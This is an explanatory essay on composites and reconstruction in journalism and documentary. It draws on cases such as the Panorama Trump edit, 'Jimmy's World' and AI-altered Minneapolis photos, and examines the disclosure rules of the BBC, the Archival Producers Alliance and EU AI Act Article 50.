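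Trump must answer questions under oath by January 22, 2027, and Kuntz has ordered the lawyers to be ready to set the date at a December 15 hearing. Both sides must be ready for trial by May 3, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s BBC Defamation Case Gets a New Deposition Deadline* (2026). The BBC argues that a Florida court has no power over a program aimed at British viewers, and that Trump, who won the election a week later, suffered no harm. It also denies "actual malice", which American law requires public figures to prove. Actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly ignoring the possibility.

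The BBC also argues that it was condensing a 70-minute speech, as broadcasters routinely do. Most such cuts are harmless because they preserve the speaker's meaning. The cut in *Panorama* connected the march to the fighting, which Trump had not done in those words. Whether the speech as a whole incited the riot was open to debate. The House of Representatives impeached Trump over it, and the Senate acquitted him. *Panorama* could have played both passages, told viewers how far apart they were, and made the case for incitement openly.

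Trump has also told reporters that the BBC used AI to insert words he never said. That is false, as Sanders (2026) noted in *Trump granted delay in $10 billion BBC lawsuit deposition*. He spoke all the words, and the editors needed only ordinary editing software to mislead people with them, so a process label disclosing AI use would not have applied.

### Quotation marks

Print journalists have a stricter rule for speech, which is that the words between quotation marks must be the speaker's own, in their original order. The Christian Science Monitor's 1984 editorial *Factual reporting* stated the core of the rule as "Quotations must be accurate." A writer who leaves something out marks the gap with an ellipsis, puts any added word in square brackets, and starts a new quotation for a remark made on another occasion. If the notes hold only the gist, the writer paraphrases without quotation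 marks. Many newsrooms forbid reporters even to correct a speaker's grammar.

Punctuation alone doesn't make a merged quotation honest, because readers assume that words inside a single pair of quotation marks were spoken together. If a newspaper had printed the *Panorama* version of the speech as one sentence with an ellipsis in the middle, few readers would have guessed that the ellipsis covered 55 minutes.

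The best-known legal dispute over the rule began with a two-part article by Janet Malcolm in *The New Yorker* in 1983. Its subject, the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, sued. Malcolm later recalled in *The New York Review of Books* that he accused her of inventing the quotations on which her portrait of him was largely based. She acknowledged that she had combined several conversations into one long monologue, set at a single lunch in a Berkeley restaurant. In 1991 the Supreme Court accepted that readers generally take quotation marks to enclose a speaker's exact words, but held that deliberately changing those words is not knowing falsehood under libel law unless the change materially alters their meaning. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

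The law therefore allows writers more freedom than their profession does. Merging separate conversations into one lunch may be lawful if it reports Masson's views fairly, but it still gives readers a false picture of the conversation, including what each of his remarks was replying to. Newsrooms have good reason to keep the stricter rule, because readers can't see the notes and so can't judge which changes were material.

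### Characters who stand for several people

On September 28, 1980, *The Washington Post* printed "Jimmy's World" on its front page. The reporter, Janet Cooke, described an eight-year-old heroin addict, his mother and her boyfriend, a dealer who injected the boy while Cooke watched. Green (1981), the newspaper's ombudsman, an independent critic on its staff, reconstructed the affair in *THE PLAYERS*. Cooke had begun with solid material from social workers and drug experts, including 145 pages of handwritten notes and two hours of taped interviews. When she mentioned an eight-year-old addict to her editor, Milton Coleman, he told her that this was the story and to go after it. She could not find the boy, but a week later she said she had found another.

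The police searched Washington for 17 days. The story won a Pulitzer Prize in April 1981 but collapsed within two days, after a newspaper in Cooke's home town noticed false claims in her official biography. "It was a fabrication," she told a colleague. "I did so much work on it, but it's a composite." She resigned, and the *Post* gave up the prize.

Cooke's term "composite" was too generous, because a composite in the strict sense is based on real people and Jimmy was invented. Bob Woodward, the editor in charge of local news, found "echoes" of the story throughout her notes but no sign that she had interviewed a child who used heroin, and she later admitted in writing that she had never met one. The details of the scene were plausible because they drew on real information.

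The title character of Michael Finkel's *New York Times Magazine* article "Is Youssouf Malé a Slave?" was a composite of several young men, according to Adweek's *Before there was Jayson Blair, there was Michael Finkel*. The newspaper published an editors' note and fired Finkel.

In June 1984 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the *New Yorker* writer Alastair Reid had spent decades creating composite scenes and conversations in articles that the magazine presented as nonfiction. Reid had volunteered this information himself. *The New Republic*'s *Department of Amplification* lists some of the inventions: a Spanish bar full of talkative locals, an opinionated taxi driver, and a grandniece who was really Reid's son. According to Wikipedia's *Alastair Reid (poet)*, Reid said that he was after "a larger truth, of which facts form a part". The magazine's editor, William Shawn, at first vouched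 for Reid's integrity but conceded within weeks that the inventions had been a mistake.

### Why the penalties were heavier

Cooke and Finkel lost their jobs, and the *Panorama* edit helped end two careers at the top of the BBC. By contrast, ABC's anchor apologized for the staged Felix Bloch scene, and NBC moved its re-creations to another division. But the pattern has exceptions. *Mighty Times* kept its Oscar, Reid kept his place at *The New Yorker*, and nobody lost a job over the polar bears. These are only the cases that became famous, so they are a rough guide at best.

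Part of the difference is that audiences have less chance of noticing a composite. Viewers may spot an actor or an odd camera angle in a reenactment, but a clean splice of a man's real voice sounds like him talking, and someone who checks each half will find it genuine. A reenactment could also have been presented as a labeled dramatization, an accepted form on television, but newspapers had no such form for reporting. The *Monitor* allowed that magazines, though never newspapers, might offer a hybrid of fact and invention with a label "up front", but it ruled that in journalism "There can be no composites."

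The importance of the false belief explains more of the exceptions. Police spent 17 days looking for Jimmy because readers believed that a particular child was in danger. A week before the vote, *Panorama* misled viewers about what a presidential candidate had said. People who mistook a captive bear for a wild one did not act on the mistake, and it injured nobody's reputation. Other factors made the punishments worse. Cooke had lied about her education and stuck to her story under questioning, and the *Panorama* edit concerned a man with the power and the will to sue.

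### Protecting sources and conveying a typical truth

Shawn later argued that Reid had altered details in his reports from Franco's Spain to shield his sources from reprisals. This defense is serious, because police in a small town might identify an unnamed critic by elimination, and blending three critics into one gives each of them some cover. But Reid had not mentioned the danger when he explained himself to the *Journal*, and protecting sources can't account for all the changes. *The New Republic* pointed to an anecdote in which Reid tells the poet Czesław Miłosz that they were born in the same year, although Reid was 15 years younger.

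Even when the danger is real, the writer can usually remove details without inventing any. Before "Jimmy's World" appeared, the *Post*'s lawyer suggested saying that the boyfriend came from "the South" instead of Atlanta and cutting a reference to public housing. If the man had existed, those changes would have hidden his identity without telling readers anything false. If removing details isn't enough, the writer can change some and tell readers so without naming anyone.

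Keeping sources secret can also shield the writer from scrutiny. Cooke had been promised that she could keep the family anonymous, and no editor learned their supposed full names or address until the day her story fell apart. In the years that followed, newspapers began to require reporters to tell an editor who their unnamed sources were, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *The fabulist who changed journalism* (2016). This rule lets a source stay hidden from the public while a second person confirms that the source exists.

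The other defense is that a composite conveys what is typical. Six weeks after "Jimmy's World", the *Post* printed a letter from a doctor saying that American cities were "full of Jimmys", and Woodward found it reassuring. The documentary directors who appealed to a "higher truth" reasoned similarly. But if cases are common, a reporter should be able to find one. The *Post* had assigned six reporters to look for another Jimmy on that theory. Cooke and a colleague, Courtland Milloy, searched for seven hours without finding one, and Milloy noticed that Cooke didn't know the neighborhood where she said the boy lived.

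A composite may not even be typical. Suppose that one addict in ten is a child, one in ten lives in a comfortable home and one in ten has a parent who also uses heroin. If these traits were unrelated, only one addict in a thousand would have all three. Real traits tend to go together more than that, but a writer who combines the most striking feature of each of several people still ends up with somebody rarer than any of them. The honest way to report that something is common is to say so and give the evidence, such as the social workers' estimates in Cooke's notes.

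*The New Republic* offered Reid a more limited defense, that the bars and taxis were decoration and had little to do with whether his reports were sound. That is fair for a detail like a sunset, but less fair for a taxi driver whose political opinions serve as evidence, or for the Barcelona bar where Reid described customers jeering at Franco on television. Reid had watched the broadcast in a private house. American readers would have drawn different conclusions about the regime's grip from Spaniards mocking a dictator in public than from Spaniards mocking him at home.

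Disclosure makes some composites acceptable, but mostly outside journalism. Barack Obama told readers of *Dreams from My Father* that some of its characters were composites. Sarkisian (2012), in *Composite Characters*, a letter to the *American Journalism Review*, asked the magazine's editor, Rem Rieder, what he thought of that. Rieder disliked the device but gave Obama credit for disclosing it, and said that he would not use such material in reporting unless he characterized it carefully. Readers of a memoir can accept such a notice because they mainly want the author's recollection, but a notice would have destroyed the appeal of "Jimmy's World," which depended on Jimmy being real.

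### Composites nobody assembled

AI output is often a composite. An image generator learns from a vast number of pictures, and the street scene it produces shows no particular street unless the user gives it a picture to work from. A language model can combine facts from several documents into one sentence. In the older cases, somebody knew or could check what had been combined. Cooke knew that Jimmy was not a real child, and *Panorama*'s editors could have looked up when Trump made each remark. People who use an AI system usually have no record of what it combined, so they may pass on a false combination without intending to.

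They therefore have to check whether these people, words and events were ever together. Genuine source material is not enough to establish this, as the shots of Watts show. For example, every statement in an AI summary may match something in the documents even though the summary merges two meetings that took place a year apart.

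## Deciding whether to make an AI reconstruction and whether to disclose it

A producer who wants to use AI to show something that happened has to decide whether to make the material at all before deciding what to tell the audience about it. A label does not make every reconstruction acceptable. ABC's scene of Felix Bloch handing over a briefcase would have been unfair to him even with the word "simulation" on it, since nobody had proved that he passed secrets.

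### Whether to make it

The first of the older conventions, that a reconstruction needs evidence others can check, is harder to meet with an image generator than with actors. A director who stages a street of the 1850s has to choose the hats, the shop signs and the faces, and can ask a historian about each. An image generator fills in all of these from a one-line request, and the crew may not notice that there were choices to make. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED described an AI clip of a California Gold Rush town that looked quite unlike a real one.

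The Archival Producers Alliance's *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires* is the French edition of guidelines that the group issued in September 2024. The Alliance says part of the problem is that most film and sound archives are still not digitized, so AI models are trained on an incomplete record. It wants filmmakers to take as much care over a generated scene as over a conventional re-creation, and considers generated scenes riskier because they take so little time and money to make.

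If a record exists, the case for generating a substitute is weak. The Alliance asks filmmakers who plan to simulate a real person whether they have made a reasonable search for material showing that person at the place and time in question. Its members earn their living from such searches, but the advice is sound because the search may turn up material that contradicts the filmmakers' beliefs, which a generated picture would only repeat.

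The person portrayed should also agree, if they can. Haley Watson kept her subject, Jaime, involved throughout the work on the synthetic voice in *On Top*, according to the Producers Guild of America's *Tool Kit* (2025). The dead cannot agree, and the Alliance asks filmmakers to consider extra precautions for people who can't give informed consent. The BBC's guidance for program-makers, *The use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), normally rules out cloning a real person's voice without consent. Exceptions need a strong editorial justification and must not risk creating a "false history". For example, producers should not normally use a cloned voice to read out a speech. Even if the words were accurate, listeners would hear emphasis and pauses that the speaker may never have used, in what sounds like a recording of the occasion.

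The Alliance warns that synthetic pictures that can't be told apart from primary sources may spread beyond the film they were made for into classrooms and other films, and permanently confuse the historical record. The Auschwitz Memorial already has to deal with AI-made "historical photos" of the camp. Token Runner's *Animating the Archive* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Memorial said of one, "no such photo was ever taken".

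AI reconstruction is sometimes justified. For *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), David France used machine learning to cover the faces of gay and lesbian Chechens in danger with those of American activists. Viewers don't see the speakers' real faces but still get their testimony, and the BBC's guidance accepts a "deepfake" face for the same purpose. The Alliance also sees promise in reconstructing stories that nobody recorded or that someone deliberately suppressed. These stories most need reconstructing, but viewers also have the least to check a reconstruction against, so the evidence behind it has to be stronger.

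### Altered pictures of the news

Events in Minneapolis in January 2026 tested the older rule that news programs should not normally reconstruct current events. On January 22, federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest at a church in neighboring St. Paul. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photograph of the arrest. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House then posted a version in which Levy Armstrong was in tears. *Beware* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, pointed out that the White House version also darkened her skin.

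A Google system for detecting digital watermarks initially flagged the picture, according to The Intercept (2026), but people looking at it had no watermark or other sign of alteration to warn them, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. An official answered the criticism with "The memes will continue". The next day Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

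On January 24 immigration agents in the city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Videos of the shooting spread quickly, and so did altered pictures of Pretti. PolitiFact (2026) rated false the claim that an AI-manipulated image of him holding a gun was a real photograph. The cable channel MS NOW broadcast a portrait that AI had changed, for instance by giving him broader shoulders. The channel told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realizing it was edited, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026).

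The most instructive picture purported to show the moments before the shooting. An unidentified person had used AI to sharpen an extremely blurry frame of genuine video. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, found that one agent in the picture had no head or hands. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) also noted that a leg blended into a gun on the ground. Within a week, Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor (The Peninsula, *'Misrepresent reality'*, 2026). His office expressed regret and said staff had not realized it was edited (Particle, *AI-Manipulated Alex Pretti Image Reaches Senate as MS NOW Edits Coverage*).

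Whoever sharpened the frame may have wanted only to make it clearer. Older enlargement software estimates each new pixel from its neighbors, so the result is bigger but no more detailed. Generative sharpening adds detail, using a model trained on blurred pictures paired with their sharp originals to predict what usually lies behind a given blur. When the blur is slight, only a few sharp pictures fit it, and the output is probably close to the truth. When the blur is heavy, thousands fit, and the software returns one of them at full sharpness, with nothing to mark which edges came from the camera. Viewers could at least see from the missing head that something was wrong, but a more convincing guess would have given them no warning. In a disputed shooting, the position of a hand or a gun can decide what people believe.

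The reasons for the older rule apply unchanged to such a picture, and sharpening has to count as reconstruction when the software adds details the camera missed. The BBC's guidance is much stricter, allowing news and factual journalism only "a sympathetic crop" and minor changes to brightness and contrast.

A label would not have solved the problem. The words "AI-enhanced" suggest that the software recovered more of what the camera captured. An accurate notice would have to explain that the software had guessed the details, and an editor who had to print that would have no reason to prefer the picture to the blurry frame. Even with a label, the weeping photograph would still have humiliated a real woman by showing her doing something she did not do.

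The rule shouldn't stop newsrooms from explaining an event visually. A diagram that places each person where several videos agree they stood is also a reconstruction of current news, but nobody mistakes it for footage, and its makers can leave unknown positions blank. Newsrooms should avoid photorealistic reconstructions, which can't leave anything blank. News programs may also report on pictures that others have altered, if the alteration is the story. MS NOW's mistake was to use an altered picture as an ordinary portrait, and the older duty to check outside material covers that.

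### The BBC's test for disclosure

Once a producer has good reason to make a reconstruction, the BBC applies three paragraphs of its Editorial Guidelines, each with a different threshold. Under 3.4.16, the BBC must not "knowingly and materially mislead audiences", and producers may need to label content to avoid doing so. The word "knowingly" exempts producers who were themselves fooled, although another paragraph requires them to verify digital material. "Materially" exempts false beliefs that don't affect the viewer's understanding. Because the rule is about misleading people, the test depends on what they end up believing, so a tiny change may need a caption even though an enormous one that everyone can see may not.

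Under paragraph 3.4.26, producers should make sure that digital creation and manipulation, including synthetic content, do not change what events mean, "alter the impact of genuine material", or "otherwise materially mislead audiences". The phrase about impact is broader than the one about meaning, since software can make a photograph more moving or frightening without changing any fact in it. The word "otherwise" suggests that the concern is still deception, so a producer could argue that altering the impact is acceptable if the audience knows. But unlike 3.4.16, this paragraph does not offer labeling as a remedy, so the cautious reading is that it limits what producers may make.

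Paragraph 3.4.29 requires any use of AI to be "transparent and clear to the audience". It omits the word "materially", so read literally it covers even software that removes hiss from an interview. The next sentence softens this by asking producers to inform people in a way that suits the context, and suggests explaining how and why they used AI. A BBC production that uses AI therefore nearly always needs some kind of process label under 3.4.29, and 3.4.16 determines whether it also needs a reconstruction label.

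A disclosure rule without a threshold stops producers from deciding in their own favor that a change was too small to mention, as the flea-market filmmaker did with his home movies. But notices about trivial processing make people doubt genuine records, as Instagram discovered with the photograph of the Galata Tower. The code for British broadcasters outside the BBC contains no general duty of this kind. The regulator, Ofcom, takes the position in its *Note to Broadcasters* that existing rules, including those on materially misleading material, are enough to protect audiences from synthetic media.

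### The archival producers' scope

The Alliance instead sets its threshold by listing what it is not concerned with. *Is There an Ethical Path for GenAI in Documentaries?*, an IndieWire article, called the Alliance's guidelines the first for the whole documentary industry. They leave out minor alterations to existing material, such as retouching, restoration and "upresing" (increasing the resolution). They cover changes to a primary source only if these alter its meaning in a way likely to mislead the audience, but they cover the creation of new material whether or not it misleads anyone.

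The word "minor" matters most in the exemption. The software that sharpened the Minneapolis frame increased its resolution, which is on the list of exempt techniques, but the alteration was not minor. A filmmaker who remembered only the list would wrongly conclude that the frame fell outside the guidelines. When the Alliance drew up the list, people could still think of upscaling as a technical step that leaves the content alone, but newer tools have made that assumption unsafe. It is better to judge an alteration by what the output contains than by the name of the tool.

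Section 1C of the guidelines is more specific. It encourages filmmakers to preserve a source's original form or warn the audience that they have changed it. Preserving the form means keeping black-and-white pictures black and white, keeping stills still, and keeping the frame's original proportions. The Alliance reasons that the form carries information about when and where a picture was made. Turning a photograph into a moving image could suggest that "a moving image camera was at an event when it was not". Widening a photograph with *generative fill*, a tool that invents content for an empty area, could add people, buildings or even empty space that changes what the photograph seems to show.

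The Alliance wants filmmakers to be especially careful when making real people appear to say or do things they did not, altering or creating footage, photographs or sound of a real event or place, or generating a realistic historical scene that never happened. Nobody enforces this guidance, but a filmmaker who doesn't tell the production's lawyers and insurers about AI material may get bad advice from them.

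### The EU's deepfake rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to disclose that deepfakes are artificially generated or manipulated. Article 3 defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A separate part of Article 50 covers text.

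The definition doesn't require that anyone intended to deceive or that the deception matters. It covers material that falsely appears to be either "authentic" or "truthful", so a reconstruction that is accurate in every detail still qualifies if it falsely appears to be a recording. Material that nobody would take for real falls outside the definition, however much AI was used to make it. The Act does not explain whether "existing" persons include the dead, though an animated portrait of a dead person usually also shows a real place or event, which could bring it within the definition.

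The Act requires a process label, meaning one that describes how the material was made. The words "artificially generated or manipulated" would satisfy it for a clip of a massacre that AI invented and for footage of a real massacre in which AI changed the weather. A producer can therefore comply and still leave the audience unsure whether anything on screen is a record of real events, so whether to add a reconstruction label is a separate decision.

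The duty falls only on deployers, meaning those who use an AI system other than in a personal, non-professional activity. A private person who sharpened the Minneapolis frame with AI for a personal account would therefore have no duty under the article. A channel that copied the result without knowing AI had altered it would also be hard to call a deployer on the Act's wording, because it did not use the AI system itself. The BBC's duty to verify covers this kind of case, which the law seems to miss. The Act does apply to deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use the output.

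Article 50(4) relaxes the duty for content in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". The deployer must still disclose that the generated or manipulated material exists, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This partly accommodates directors who dislike captions. A feature documentary, unlike a news bulletin, can reasonably claim to be a creative work. Its maker should still be wary of relying too heavily on the exception, which makes most sense for works whose audience already expects invention, because a documentary's audience expects the opposite.

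Member states set the penalties within the ceilings in Article 99. For breaches of Article 50, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of the offender's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower of the two applies to small and medium-sized companies. A separate exemption covers uses that the law authorizes for detecting or prosecuting crime.

### Six cases under the three tests

The answers below apply to a documentary about real people or events. The EU column is based on a reading of the Act's text, not on court decisions.

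| What the maker does with AI | BBC: disclose? | Archival Producers Alliance: disclose? | EU Article 50(4): disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorizes black-and-white film | Yes; not allowed in news | Yes, or leave it black and white | Yes, if viewers would take the color for original |
| Removes noise from a recording | A light notice under 3.4.29 | No, if the change is minor | Normally no |
| Widens a photograph with generative fill | Yes; not allowed in news | Yes | Yes, if the added part looks like a real place or person |
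| Animates a still photograph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the movement looks filmed |
| Generates a realistic scene of a past event | Yes | Yes, with extra care | Yes |
| Clones a real person's voice | Yes, and normally get consent | Yes, and get consent where possible | Yes, if it could pass for the person |

On any plausible reading, all three tests require the maker to disclose the generated scene and the cloned voice, because each is something new that an audience would take for a record.

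The three differ on noise removal because the BBC's position depends on whether producers used AI, while the other two depend on what the AI did. Under the BBC's guidance on sound, producers may remove hesitations and make a poor recording easier to hear. They should not use tools that smooth an edit by regenerating the phrase in the speaker's voice, or that change the background noise so that an interview seems to come from somewhere else. If an edit joined two distant passages of a speech, regenerating the phrase could remove the audible join and make the edit harder to find.

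Colorizing is often harmless, since few viewers would change their view of an event on learning that a gray coat was really brown. But the software also chooses the color of uniforms, flags and skin, and the altered photograph of Levy Armstrong shows that skin tone carries meaning. Under the Alliance's section 1C, the change of form is enough to call for a notice, so the filmmaker doesn't have to decide case by case whether a color matters. For a production without the BBC's editorial staff, that is a better default than a "materially misleading" test, which requires somebody to judge how much a false belief would matter. The person who ordered the effect is badly placed to make that judgment. An easy check is to show the original and the altered version to a colleague who knows neither and ask what each one proves.

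### *What Jennifer Did*

Netflix's *What Jennifer Did* (2024) led to a dispute over whether its makers had used AI without telling viewers. The film is about Jennifer Pan, a Canadian convicted of arranging an attack on her parents that killed her mother. In April 2024 the website Futurism pointed out malformed hands and garbled background objects in photographs of a cheerful young Pan, and took them as signs of AI generation or manipulation. An executive producer, Jeremy Grimaldi, told the *Toronto Star* that the photographs were real and the foreground was "exactly her", and that the filmmakers had changed the background to protect the person who supplied the photographs. He mentioned tools such as Photoshop but did not say whether the filmmakers had used AI.

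The explanation would account for a strange background but not easily for the hands. Even if protecting the source was the whole reason for altering the photographs, it was no reason to conceal the alteration, because a short caption saying that the filmmakers had disguised the background would have protected the source equally well. The film used the pictures to show what Pan had been like, and her case was still before the appeal courts at the time.

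### *14th*

Ava DuVernay's *14th* (2026) has prompted a fuller argument, because nobody disputes that AI altered its photographs. The film is about the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1868), which guarantees citizenship by birth, equal protection and due process. DuVernay showed it at the New York Film Festival in October, and it opened in cinemas on November 27 and on Netflix on December 4.

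The first half contains black-and-white photographs of African American life after slavery. DuVernay's team used AI to give some of them the appearance of depth, which she compared to the effect of a stereoscope, a viewer that shows each eye a separate picture to make a scene look solid. In others, the people "blink, laugh, and fidget, just as they might on film," as a Decider reviewer put it. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay's follow-up constitutional documentary 14th is a slop-ridden mess* (2026) compared the motion to that of a GIF, a short repeating clip. According to its critic, Monica Castillo, the moving pictures are mostly of Black social clubs and schools.

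DuVernay defended the method to *The Hollywood Reporter*, saying "We didn't use it to fabricate a person," make an avatar or put words in anyone's mouth. She said that the photographs were in the public domain and that viewers had told the filmmakers the method brought them "closer to that time in history," which was the aim. The A.V. Club's *Ava DuVernay invites you to make up your own mind about AI* (2026) adds that she asked people to see the film and decide how they felt. She also argued that filmmakers have to be realistic about how much of their work already involves such tools. Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, had told investors that the company used generative AI in 300 projects.

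Critics mostly objected to the animation on grounds of taste. Searles (2026), in *14th review* on RogerEbert.com, found that it had no narrative purpose and showed no respect for the "unique lives captured in those images". Sight and Sound's *14th review* (2026) called it a questionable attempt to bring already haunting pictures to life. Jordan Ruimy of World of Reel raised the issue of consent, since the people in the photographs can't agree to have their faces made to smile. Adlakha (2026), in *‘14th’ Review*, wrote that the handling of the archive cast doubt on the film's artistic aims. In The A.V. Club's *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (2026), Castillo argued that DuVernay could have hired actors to stage the scenes or relied on the photographs themselves.

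Comparing the animated photographs with actors helps separate the question of taste from the question of disclosure. Viewers would have recognized actors in period dress as a reenactment and known that the smiles were the actors' own. The animated photographs show the faces of people who really lived, with smiles generated by software. Each shot begins as a record and becomes a reconstruction at the first movement, with no change of face, clothes or setting to mark the switch.

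DuVernay's defense is strong on invented speech, and the film's team did not invent the people, but it is weaker on behavior. The Alliance's first warning is about making real people appear to say *or do* things they did not, and the animation shows these people laughing when they didn't. Copyright is irrelevant here, because a picture in the public domain can mislead as well as a licensed one. The animation also doesn't count as the "retouching, restoration" that the Alliance leaves out of its scope, because section 1C lists converting a still into a moving image as something to disclose.

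Section 1C's worry about a film camera hardly applies to viewers who know that film cameras had not been invented in the 1860s and 1870s. Many viewers don't know this, however, and the period makes the invented expressions more misleading. Portrait photographers then commonly needed exposures of several seconds, so sitters held still, and a laugh would have blurred. The originals look stiff partly because of this, and the animation replaces that stiffness with mannerisms the photographer could not have recorded.

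The effect's stated aim of bringing people closer to the period is awkward under the BBC's paragraph 3.4.26, because it means altering the impact of genuine material. DuVernay has no obligation to the BBC, but a producer making the same film for it would have to show that the audience knew about the effect. The EU's test depends on how the shots look. Castillo compared them to the enchanted photographs in the *Harry Potter* films, which suggests that nobody would think them authentic, whereas Decider's phrase "just as they might on film" suggests that some people would. If many viewers in the EU would think the shots authentic, they are likely to count as deepfakes there. The exception for creative works would then allow a discreet notice but still require one.

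Whether the released film labels the animated shots remains unconfirmed. On October 28 Token Runner, a site that explains AI news, could not establish this and had found no mention of a label in the reviews, trailers and press notes it read. Neither Searles in October nor Sight and Sound in late November mentioned one. This is only weak evidence that there are no labels, since critics don't always report captions. Netflix's public rules on generative AI don't settle what it asks of documentary makers. Netflix promises them "separate, specific guidance", which Token Runner could not find in public.

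DuVernay has at least been open about the technique in interviews, which the Alliance would count in her favor, since it recommends acknowledging AI in publicity. But the film will go on streaming to people who never read the publicity. They need to know which photographs were animated with software if they are to decide for themselves, as she asks.

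## Recording what the reconstruction rests on

The production team can tell viewers which photographs in *14th* the software animated only if someone kept a list, because memory is unreliable after months of editing. A maker who wants to disclose honestly therefore needs two sets of notes, one on how the team made each item and one on the evidence for what it shows.

### The production's own records

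The Archival Producers Alliance asks filmmakers to be open with their audience and with the crew, lawyers, insurers, distributors and people who appear in the film. The work begins with a search for real records. The Alliance requests this search only when filmmakers plan to simulate a person, but it makes as much sense for a street or a storm. It is worth recording which archives the team searched, when, and what it found, because "no footage exists" is a factual claim, and a producer without these notes can say only that nobody on the team has seen any.

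Editors often drop in a temporary picture to test whether a sequence works, and a convincing one may stay there after the person who made it has left. The Alliance suggests putting a temporary watermark on every synthetic item during production. It also wants team members to keep one another informed about what is generated, and to look out for deepfakes and doctored photographs from outside, which won't carry the watermark and have reached some archives as well as the internet. Squire passes on similar advice that any generated material in the pitch decks and short promotional reels producers use to raise money should carry a note that it can't go into the finished film.

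The central document is the cue sheet, a log of each item's position and origin. Productions have long kept one for music. The Alliance suggests these entries for each AI item the team makes.

| Entry | What it is useful for |
|---|---|
| Prompts | They show what the team asked for and, by omission, what it left to the software |
| Software version, with its terms and conditions | Another version may give a different picture, and the terms affect who may use the result |
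| Date of creation | It ties the item to the terms then in force and to the research the team had by then |
| Reference material and its copyright status | It identifies the real picture or recording the item started from, and any license the team needs |
| Description and timecodes | They let someone find the item, write a notice for it or remove it |

The Alliance suggests recording only the description and timecodes for items from a third party, presumably because the team has no access to the prompts. Producers should still ask the supplier for the rest.

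The Archival Producers Alliance's *APA GenAI Tracker / Cue Sheet* is a template for this log. A streamlined version may be all a lawyer needs, but the Alliance recommends the fuller one for fact-checking and in case distributors, critics or viewers later question an item. Squire explains that the log also helps producers obtain errors and omissions insurance, which covers legal claims over a film's content. AI tools may draw on copyrighted material, and the producers may be unable to claim copyright in the output.

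### Why a prompt is not evidence

Even a complete cue sheet of this kind doesn't establish whether the event looked like the picture. If the prompt asks for a gray wool coat, the log shows only that somebody asked for one. The color of the real coat needs a separate source, and the Alliance's list has no entry for such sources. The closest is its entry for reference material, but a photograph that guided the software may show a different man in a different town.

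Broadcasters' rule that a reconstruction needs verifiable evidence is hard to meet with generated images because the generator fills in every part of the picture. The prompt steers the result, and patterns from the training pictures determine whatever the prompt leaves open. A realistic image of a ferry leaving a pier in 1931 will also include a tide level, a number of passengers and an expression on the captain's face, whether or not any source mentions them.

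Running the same prompt several times exposes some of the guesses, because the prompt did not determine the details that change. Details that stay the same need just as much checking, since the model may, for example, put a flat cap on every man of the 1930s. A longer prompt helps only if research supports the added details, because otherwise the writer has invented them.

### Grading a scene

The following example is invented. The ship, the sinking and the documents do not exist.

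A documentary is about why the captain of a small ferry, the *Annie Doyle*, put to sea one November afternoon in 1931, shortly before it sank. No one filmed the departure, and the official inquiry never discovered the captain's reasons. The producers generate a 40-second scene of the ferry leaving and list ten things that viewers will see or hear. They grade each detail *documented* if a checkable source states or shows it for this event, *inferred* if they reasoned to it from other evidence, and *invented* if nothing supports it.

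| Detail | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry has one funnel and a white deckhouse | Photograph of the ship, 1929 | Documented |
| It leaves at 4:40 p.m. | Harbor log | Documented |
| Fog lies on the water | Lighthouse weather book | Documented |
| Cattle stand on the foredeck | Cargo list | Documented |
| Passengers wear heavy coats | The month, and pictures of other ferries | Inferred |
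| Lamps shine on deck | Regulations required them after sunset, and the log puts the departure after sunset | Inferred |
| The engine thuds slowly | Museum recording of the same model | Inferred |
| A child waves from the rail | None | Invented |
| The captain has a lined, bearded face | None, as no portrait survives | Invented |
| The mate points at the fog and the captain shakes his head | None, as no witness described this | Invented |

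Four details are documented, three are inferred and three are invented. Although seven of the ten have some support, the last row rules the scene out, because the producers invented the answer to the film's main question by showing the captain ignoring a warning. Labeling the scene would not make it fair to him.

If the producers cut only that exchange, the count becomes four, three and two, and a notice could read: "AI-generated reconstruction. The ship, hour, fog and cargo come from records. The captain's face and the passengers are imagined." If they also show the captain from behind, one invention remains, and the notice can omit the captain's face.

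Suppose that only the photograph and the month of the sinking had survived. The hour, the fog and the cattle would then be inventions, and so would the lamps, which the producers had inferred from the hour. Of the original ten details, one would be documented, two inferred and seven invented. In an honest notice, the producers would have to tell viewers that the ship looked like this but nearly everything else was a guess. Viewers would learn as much from the photograph and a line of narration, so the producers should use those instead.

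No fixed ratio can decide such cases, because the totals depend on how finely the producers divide the picture. If they entered the funnel, the deckhouse, the hull and the ship's name separately, the documented total would rise from four to seven with no new evidence. The totals are a warning sign, but it matters more whether the story depends on any of the invented details, so producers should grade those first.

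### The London Charter

Archaeologists and museum specialists faced this problem before image generators existed. Someone building a computer model of a Roman theater has to choose a height for its walls even if only the foundations survive. The London Charter, which digital heritage specialists drew up in 2006 and revised in 2009, asks the makers of such models to document them well enough for others to evaluate them. Users should be able to tell whether they are seeing a site as it exists now, a restoration based on evidence or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain the facts are.

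The Charter also asks makers to record their reasoning, and calls this record *paradata*. A list of sources would include the excavation report, while the paradata would explain why the team concluded from it that the theater had three tiers of seats. Makers should note where one hypothesis depends on another, as the ferry's lamps depended on its time of departure. If a later excavation shows that a wall stood elsewhere, other scholars can then work out which parts of the model have to change.

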